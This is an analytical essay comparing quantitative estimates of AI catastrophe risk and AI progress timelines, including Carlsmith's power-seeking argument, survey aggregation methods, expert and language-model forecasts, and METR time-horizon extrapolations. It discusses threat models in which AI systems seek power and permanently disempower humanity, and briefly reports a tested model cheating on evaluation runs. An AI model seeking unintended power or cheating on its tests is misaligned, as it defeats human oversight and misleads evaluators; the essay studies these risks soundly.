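The cyberattack modellers could start from crimes that already happen, but nobody has a record of AI systems taking control away from humanity, so estimates of that risk come from chains of argument or from forecasters' overall judgement. The chain that dominates the quantitative work comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Bates reported in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that a search of the forums where people debate AI risk found eleven risk models with explicit steps and numbers. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that put new numbers into much the same structure.

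### Six premises that multiply to 5 percent

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system whose goal is slightly wrong may try to gain power that nobody meant it to have.

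Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
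| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% probabilities for the third and fifth premises together shrink the product by a factor of more than six. Carlsmith found the third premise hard to judge because he expected developers to struggle to control the goals of systems they train on behaviour alone, but developers could also restrict what a system can do, monitor it and test it before release. He gave the fifth a low probability because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from a total loss of human control, and governments would probably react to it.

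When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent, but Bates found no new values for the individual premises. Raising the two 40 percent premises to 56 percent would roughly double the result, but so would many other changes, and a reader can't tell which he had in mind.

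### The objection to long chains

Critics say that multiplying through a long chain of premises makes the final probability too low, and Carlsmith accepts that it could. When people estimate a later premise, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, safety has gone badly wrong, and someone who forgets this will set premise 5 too low. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90 percent will give a chain of ten near-certainties a probability of at most about 35 percent.

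The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. A company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound, even for power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that they control.

Carlsmith replies to the other objections that a short chain of premises can hide conditions that must all hold. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This is weak evidence, because he made both sets of estimates and knew the first answer when he made the second. He also doubts that rewriting the argument removes much bias.

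Replacing the list of conditions can change the risk estimate far more than shortening it. The AI researcher Nate Soares treats disaster as the default, which humanity escapes only if several things go right. Suppose someone gives each of six conditions a 60 percent probability. The risk of catastrophe is 4.7 percent if catastrophe requires all six conditions, but 95 percent if survival requires all six.

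*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, gives the case for each view. A fixed list of things that must go right leaves out muddling through, which is how humanity has survived earlier threats. On the other hand, many developers are working on these systems, and any one of them might cause the catastrophe. The MTAIR team thinks people should be uncertain about which view to choose, because the choice depends on how they expect the danger to arise.

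### How 18.7 percent became 1.6 percent

Bates kept most of Carlsmith's structure but took the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most of what people can) as given. Bates also dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause. The inputs came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7 percent, while respondents' direct estimates of that risk averaged 23.2 percent.

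Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the results, calculated by multiplying all 5,000 together and taking the 5,000th root.

Suppose three forecasters put a risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The ordinary mean is 3.7 percent and the geometric mean is 1 percent. If the first forecaster lowers the estimate to one in a million, the ordinary mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean falls to 0.1 percent. (Bates averaged the odds instead of the probabilities, which makes little difference when the risks are small.)

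The two means measure different things. Among 3,000 worlds, with 1,000 at each of the original three levels of risk, about 1, 10 and 100 would end in catastrophe. That is 111 in all, or 3.7 percent. So if the three levels are equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe is the ordinary mean. Critics of the essay made this point and put the ordinary mean of its 5,000 results at 9.7 percent. With independent draws, that figure should match the product of the average answers, so the 9.7 and the 18.7 cannot come from quite the same inputs.

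The geometric mean is useful for combining opinions, but Bates's 5,000 results are not opinions that anyone holds, because each one combines answers from different people. A commenter on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* called the geometric mean of odds a good default, with exceptions, when forecasters are equally well informed. Its supporters say it has scored better on past questions, and that an ordinary mean gives extreme views too much influence. If one person in ten answers 100 percent, for example, the ordinary mean is at least 10 percent, whatever the others say.

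Mixing people's answers also removes any link between one person's answers to different steps. Take an optimist who gives 10 percent to each of two steps and a pessimist who gives 90 percent to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1 and 81 percent, which average 41 percent. Drawing the answers to each step separately gives an average of only 25 percent. Bates acknowledges that the method fails when the steps are correlated. SaferAI's cyberattack modellers reduced this problem by keeping each expert's answers together.

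Bates borrowed the method from a study of why astronomers see no alien civilisations. It works there because the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance of none. If a coin toss decides whether the galaxy has billions of civilisations or none, the average is in the billions, but the chance of none is 50 percent. For AI, the quantity being estimated is already a probability, so averaging its possible values gives the overall risk. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0 or 10 percent, the risk before the toss is 5 percent.

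Bates's more useful point is that if the true risk is either very low or very high, finding out which could be very valuable for planning, because the two cases call for different policies. About half of the 5,000 simulated results were below 3 percent, while around 5 percent were at 50 percent or higher. But the simulation cannot establish that the true risk is at one of these extremes, because a wide spread of survey answers shows only that people disagree.

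### Adding time to the risk model

In a follow-up, the same analyst changed the structure to account for timing. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that every step towards catastrophe happens, but leaves out the possibility that something else happens first. In the new version, a solution to the safety problem or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war can come first and prevent an AI takeover. Including timing lowered the risk implied by the survey answers, from AI that escapes human control, from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent, because something else came first in about a third of the simulations that would have ended in takeover.

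The follow-up fixed the probability of each step at its mean and varied only the dates, so the fall did not come from a different average. In the survey, the median date was 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a safety solution. In a risk model that used only these medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution before the catastrophe, and a model that draws dates from individual answers includes those cases.

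The new structure has its own weaknesses. It treats safety as a single discovery that removes the risk completely. Some of the probability also moved to other disasters, so humanity gained less than the fall in AI risk suggests. The follow-up looked for one missing feature that would matter, and the one it found happened to lower the risk. Bates had earlier pointed out that the chain follows only one AGI, and that including more could raise the risk. If five AGIs each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 23 percent.

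### Letting users change the assumptions

The MTAIR team turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive tool. Users can enter a probability for each of the argument's six steps, or use those of reviewers whom Open Philanthropy (the foundation where Carlsmith worked) had asked to assess his report. They can widen the uncertainty around any of these probabilities. The tool also accepts broader arguments that do not use the six steps, such as the comparison with humans displacing other species, and users decide how much weight to give them.

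The reviewers' median was 9.15 percent. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The median therefore leaves out the people who disagreed most with the structure.

The tool also shows what happened in Bates's calculation. Starting from Carlsmith's 5 percent, the team steadily increased the uncertainty in all six inputs. The median result fell to about 0.75 percent, while the mean stayed almost level. When the team reversed the argument so that survival requires six successes, the same extra uncertainty made catastrophe look more likely. The team calls the apparent change in risk an illusion, because the chance of a catastrophe is the mean. The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. The team suspects that they are not, but the tool cannot represent links between them.

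The table compares the versions.

| Version | Structure | Inputs | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Six premises, by 2070 | One person's estimates | Single product | 5% |
| Bates | AGI assumed, no deadline, deliberate misuse excluded | 42 survey responses | Geometric mean | 1.6% |
| Follow-up, without time | Similar steps, AGI assumed by 2070 | Averages from the survey | Share of simulations | 9.8% |
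| Follow-up, with time | Race against a safety solution and other disasters | The same averages, plus dates | Share of simulations | 6.7% |
| *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* | Carlsmith's six premises | Reviewers' estimates | Median reviewer | 9.15% |

Only the two follow-up rows come close to isolating a change in structure. Bates's survey respondents were more worried than Carlsmith had been in 2021, but the choice of average hid this and made the drop from 5 to 1.6 percent look like a finding about AI.

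### Forecasts without stated steps

Other forecasters give only the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents answers collected in May and June 2026 from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on past questions) and members of the public. The institute counts an event as a catastrophe if, within a five-year period, it kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, which is over 800 million people at today's population. An AI catastrophe is one that AI directly causes.

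In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard where language models answer similar questions. The table gives the median expert's forecasts and the dashboard's first results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and the earlier report. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

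| AI catastrophe by | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12.3% |

The expert figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's because they cover different outcomes. AI systems could permanently take power without killing anyone, which would count for Carlsmith but not for the panel. The panel would count a disaster that killed a billion people, even if humanity later recovered.

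The size of the event matters even more. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, used a threshold of around a million deaths for a catastrophe. Its experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if the world carried on as usual. Someone who quoted only "the chance of an AI catastrophe" could give either 0.3 percent or over 10 percent without misreporting either survey.

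As with direct questions about cyber damage, the answers can include routes to catastrophe that a chain of premises would leave out, but nobody can tell which ones. The panel's written comments explain some of the reasoning. Some members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could happen, and others did not.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. In an earlier project by the institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The ordinary mean of those two figures is 10 percent and the geometric mean is 1.5 percent, but no average can settle the disagreement.

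### Four language models from two companies

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median forecast of four language models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic). Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. For a catastrophe by 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6 percent, so the other two forecasts must lie between 4.5 and 7.5 percent, which means three of the four models roughly agree.

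How much this agreement is worth depends on whether the language models make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasts have errors of typical size σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their mean is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four independent forecasts cuts the error in half. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.8, averaging four forecasts cuts the error by only 8 percent, and averaging a hundred cuts it by only 10 percent. Taking the median reduces error in much the same way.

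The four language models should not count as independent. Each company made two of them, all four were probably trained on much of the same text, and their searches can return the same pages, which may include the expert panel's published forecasts. Their forecasts are evidently not just copies of the panel's, since their figure for 2050 is three times as high. But the range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent shows only how much four related systems differ, and the error they share could be larger than that range.

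Human experts share sources too. They read the same reports and often know one another. Carlsmith warned that he discussed AI risk mostly with people who already worried about it, and that this probably affected his judgement in ways he could not correct. The formula also applies to human experts, so a large panel is less reassuring than its size suggests.

The institute has some evidence that language models forecast well, because in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Researchers could use the errors on such tests to estimate ρ for ordinary questions. But skill and correlation measured on questions that are soon answered may not carry over to a catastrophe in 2050. AIRO also forecasts smaller losses from AI, though, and some of those forecasts can be checked much sooner.

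### Should experts publish a personal number?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". News outlets reported the statement, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger's figure is at least five times the panel's 2 percent. The gap is even wider than that ratio because his figure covers a more extreme event, the death of everyone rather than a tenth of humanity, and a period that ends well before the panel's date of 2050.

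"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging these estimates is a good way to start a conversation about AI. Forecasters normally earn trust by setting a deadline and waiting to see what happens, but this doesn't work for a forecast that everyone will die. Harford adds that people often make predictions to attract attention or build a reputation, and that alarm about AI can draw attention away from risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

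Even an accurate number may not help with decisions. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. They needed to know about laptops and game consoles, which they could not have learned from a correct total. Similarly, a government cannot work out which safeguard to build from a 10 percent estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe.

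Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, objects that when an expert gives such a probability, most listeners assume a well-understood procedure produced it, as with a weather forecast or the odds of surviving an operation. A client whose financial adviser puts the chance of ruin at 0.05 percent would be angry to learn that the number was a guess, even a sincere one.

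Defenders answer that a probability describes how unsure the speaker is. That is a fair account of what the speaker means, but Valentine's objection is about what listeners conclude. Carlsmith gave a better defence in 2021. He published his numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" can mean almost anything, while a number lets people find out where they disagree. This works well for his six premises, since a critic can accept five and dispute the other, but less well for a single overall figure, which a critic can only call too high or too low.

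Staying silent also has a downside, because the public has reason to want to know if researchers at the leading companies believe the risk is above 10 percent, however they arrived at the figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom Harford quotes, called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and said in the same interview that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The public learns more from hearing both statements than from hearing only one.

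Valentine suggests four ways to speak more carefully. Researchers could replace the number with words, quote a survey, or decline to give a number and explain why. They could also give the number with a warning that no good risk model exists and that experts disagree about the basic assumptions. Only this last option conveys both the researcher's own estimate and how little support it has. But Valentine concedes that people usually drop the warning when they quote the number. The CBS headline about Hubinger included the 10 percent but left out "personally" and the ten-year horizon.

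## AI timelines: when the shape of the curve decides the answer

Many estimates of harm from AI depend on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for example, judged that a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. An error in forecasting AI progress therefore causes an error in these estimates.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, because companies release new systems every few months and researchers can test them. The best-known progress forecast is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 along with a quantitative forecast that extrapolated a measured trend.

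### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. The AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. A note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) uses a logistic curve, which has the form

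chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which was about a fifth as long in its early data.

An AI's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. An AI with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

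### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. From 2024 it seemed to double every three and a half months, though on few data points. To extrapolate, a forecaster has to decide how the doubling time will behave. If it stays at T, the horizon grows exponentially from its present value H₀, and after a time t it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

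This is finite at every date. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table gives the months needed under each assumption.

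| Growth in the horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 250 working hours (about six weeks) | 44.8 | 29.3 |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 working hours (ten years) | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 250 working hours | 206.0 | 44.6 |
| Any start to infinity | never | 45.0 |

### The forecast behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, thirty times as fast, and cheaply enough to run thirty copies for every human engineer. Their simpler method extrapolated the 80 percent horizon. The table lists the method's main inputs, with 80 percent ranges in brackets.

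| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doubling times stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each is 10% shorter | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each is 10% longer | 10% | 10% |
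| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

Each simulation drew a value from every range and picked one of the three curve shapes. The forecast therefore included some structural uncertainty, but the starting horizon and the 10 percent rate were fixed. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even their "exponential" curve rose faster than exponentially in calendar time.

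Their second method began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added months for each gap between those tasks and the real job, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland estimated the gap for "unknown unknowns" at 5.5 months, with a range from 1 to 30.

| Forecast in April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
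| Time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| RE-Bench plus gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

Lifland's overall date was later than either of his calculated ones, mostly because he expected the factors he had left out to cause delays.

### A starting point that hardly mattered

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast. It pointed out that the curve whose doubling times shrink reaches infinity on a date that does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a change by a factor of 60 billion, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, because more than half of the simulations did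 not use the shrinking curve. But an extrapolation should depend more than this on the measurement it starts from.

METR's eleven data points did not determine which curve to use. Titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters. The curves matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for giving some of the data more weight. Their dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

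The RE-Bench method had a similar weakness. To forecast when AI would score 1.5, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which meant guessing its ceiling. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 from their central guess of 2.0 moved the date by only about half a year. Titotal pointed out that all these ceilings lay above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target score.

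### What the forecasters corrected

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, acknowledges several errors but denies that the model was bad. The main error was a bug in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. Halfway between today's speed-up of 1.1 and the superhuman coder's 8.5, the program used 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing this moved the median forecast nine months later.

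The fix and earlier corrections together moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted many of the earlier corrections. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The largest earlier correction, which accounted for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, moved the median by 13 months. Using a range for the rate instead of a fixed 10 percent moved it by only one month.

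The project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is consistent, but it makes the curve's influence even clearer. Under the 10 percent rule, the horizon would take about 36 doublings and 160 years to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. Starting at 15 nanoseconds therefore delays the six-week horizon by either 15 months or 160 years, depending on whether the first doubling time also changes.

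The project now gives more than the original 45 percent weight to the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the last, for two reasons. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Long tasks also share skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle month-long tasks may need to learn little more to handle year-long ones. Titotal doubted this because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

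The first argument implies that the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is ever built, but not that it will bend soon. These arguments only loosely constrain the curve, as Lifland's own intuitions about difficulty show. He judged that each doubling should take about 7 percent less effort than the last when he compared hours with weeks, but 30 percent less when he compared weeks with years. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at the 7 percent rate and after 15 months at the 30 percent rate.

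### Looking for a trend that depends less on shape

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor released that December, put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031 with Lifland's median inputs. That was about five years later than the comparable version of the earlier forecast. Roughly two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that milestone.

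The successor still favours doubling times that shrink but lets users choose another curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, found that a constant doubling time delayed the forecast for the "automated coder" by five years, to 2034. This is a slightly weaker milestone, at which AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. When he used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the forecast was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

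In its next update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that disagreement about the horizon curve leads to "vastly different predictions". It added two other trends, company revenue and how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and it prefers the second. In the simple version of that trend, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

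This trend has a clearer end point than the time horizon, but a less certain starting point. Using Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present speed-up, 1.04, would lengthen the 21 months to 44. Using 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, would shorten them to 13. The forecasters find it somewhat encouraging that the three methods produced similar dates. However, the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

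### Which curve the measurements favour

In August 2025, GPT-5 was only slightly behind AI 2027's forecast. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, and the forecast's median inputs imply about 32 minutes for that month, whether each doubling takes the same time as the last or less. The first comparison looked worse because it used AI 2027's graph, which a commenter noted showed four hours by the end of the year. That graph did not come from the forecast's simulations, and the AI Futures Project later found a bug in it.

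In late 2025 the project lengthened its estimate of the doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months, but progress then quickened. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found the exponential trend unbroken in its November 2026 update. The best AI systems could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's previous estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158. The new figure, about 110 days, is inside that interval, so it is not clear evidence that doublings are still getting shorter.

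These results favour an exponential with a doubling time of about four months over the older seven-month trend, but they barely distinguish that exponential from a curve whose doubling times shrink. In the AI 2027 forecast, which uses shrinking doubling times, the first five doublings take 4.5, 4.1, 3.6, 3.3 and 3.0 months, or 18.4 months in total. Five doublings at a constant 3.6 months take 18.0 months. The curves separate only afterwards, when the next five doublings take 10.9 months on the shrinking curve and 18.0 on the constant one.

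The choice of curve therefore still matters for the forecast. If the 80 percent horizon is still a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, it was about eight hours in November 2026. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach Jurkovic's six weeks in spring 2028 and Lifland's ten years in spring 2030. With shrinking doubling times, it would reach them in autumn 2027 and summer 2028. The overall speed-up since 2024 could be an early sign of shrinking doubling times, but Kokotajlo thought it more likely that the speed-up came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. They cannot keep expanding it at that pace.

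### Measuring week-long tasks

METR's tests are least reliable at the long horizons where the curves separate. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the AI cheated. R&D World reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if these runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The first two figures are more than four doublings apart, or over 16 months of progress at the latest rate. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

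The November update added much longer tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. They also tested AI systems on work that a computer cannot easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

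A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, it predicted horizons of only hours or days. A forecaster could get very different dates for the superhuman coder depending on which number they extrapolate.

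### Whether the original ranges held

So far, the doubling time of 3.6 months is well inside its range of 2.5 to 9 months. The ranges for the superhuman coder are still unresolved. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI systems on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. This suggests that no superhuman coder exists yet, although AI companies may have stronger systems internally.

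The early ends of the time-horizon ranges have passed, so the ranges can now be wrong only if the superhuman coder arrives after 2033 for Jurkovic's or after 2039 for Lifland's. The corrected median of November 2029 and the successor's December 2031 both fall inside Lifland's range. This is a weak test, because the range spans 14 years and both dates are themselves forecasts. Although the corrected median stayed within the range, the corrections nearly halved the probability of the outcome that made AI 2027 famous.

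The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. It calculates that at 75 percent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But that date assumes progress will keep following the scenario's curve, only more slowly.

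## What the cases share, and a reporting practice for AI harm models

The AI 2027 forecasters gave ranges for most of their inputs, but their dates depended heavily on which curve they chose, and they could not settle that choice from the measurements. In most of the other cases, analysts similarly varied what was easy to vary, and the problem came from something they had held fixed.

| Case | What the analysts varied | What they held fixed | What exposed the problem |
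|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs production | Two arbitrary scales | The terms already calculated | The next terms of the series |
| Drell–Yan production | The same two scales | The same, including a lucky cancellation | The N3LO calculation |
| Strong coupling from Z bosons | Scales, by one recipe | The pattern in which all bins move together | Fits to artificial data |
| Top-quark pairs | The event generator | One pattern of errors across all bins | A joint fit that matched the data badly |
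| Muon's magnetic moment | Which of two experiments to leave out | Reliance on electron–positron data | A third experiment and better lattice calculations |
| Collider safety | Assumptions about black holes | The soundness of the argument | Two outsiders, who found a gap in an earlier collider's report |
| Reactor safety | Failure rates | The list of accidents | An outside review, then operating experience |
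| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Experts' estimates of each input | The scenarios, and the need to complete every step | Nothing decisive yet, though human and language-model estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold |
| AI catastrophe | The probability of each premise | The chain of premises | Analysts who rebuilt the chain |
| AI timelines | Doubling times, target horizons and three curve shapes | The starting horizon and the rate at which doublings shorten | Outsiders who reran the simulation |

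These problems were mostly found when someone calculated another term, collected new data or reviewed the analysis from outside, rather than when a team re-examined its own range. A team can do some of this work itself, as CMS did when it checked the W boson mass with a second treatment of the missing terms.

### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

Physicists can usually expect omitted terms to shrink because the coupling is small, but nothing similar limits the size of the effects that an AI risk model omits. In the worked example below, letting attackers retry a failed step makes the estimated damage more than seven times as large.

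Physicists also agree on which calculation is better, since N3LO includes every term in NNLO and adds the next, but a risk modeller who adds detail may make the estimate worse. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that complex risk models were worth building on such limited data, because the results can look precise while depending on poorly supported assumptions. So when a refined estimate falls outside the old range, the refinement may be wrong.

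AI risk modelling also differs from physics in having few outcomes to score. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the best survey of scale variation had only eight NLO predictions for proton collisions to check. AI risk modellers cannot score their estimates against eight catastrophes, but they could collect eight refinements of those estimates fairly soon.

Attackers and defenders also react to each other, whereas a missing coefficient stays the same while physicists work on it. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe one attack against one set of defences at one point in time, while practices on both sides change from month to month. A team's ranges may therefore do well one year and badly the next, even if its method hasn't changed.

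The comparison with physics holds better for habits that do not depend on a small coupling. In any field, if a result changes with an arbitrary choice, the calculation is incomplete or inconsistent. Omitting the same ingredient from two predictions affects both. A team can always publish its range before the next result arrives.

### A worked example, and choices that should not matter

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at some type of attack. Each attempt has five steps with a 50 percent chance of success, and each successful attack causes $10 million of damage. The expected damage per year is

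100 × 0.5⁵ × $10m = $31m

If the chance at each step could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, the damage ranges from $10m to $78m. Many reports would go no further than a Monte Carlo simulation that draws the five chances independently and evenly between those limits. This gives a narrower 90 percent range, about $20m to $46m, because a high draw at one step tends to offset a low draw at another.

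The modellers should next vary a choice that ought to make no difference, such as how finely they split the steps. The chance of passing two steps equals the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second after the first. That is true by definition, so merging the steps should leave the estimate alone. Suppose the experts now judge the first two steps together and answer 40 percent, where their separate answers implied 25. The damage rises to

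100 × 0.4 × 0.5³ × $10m = $50m

Either the separate answers left out a link between the steps or the joint answer was given carelessly. Even if the team can't tell which, it knows that the way it drew the diagram changes the result by 60 percent.

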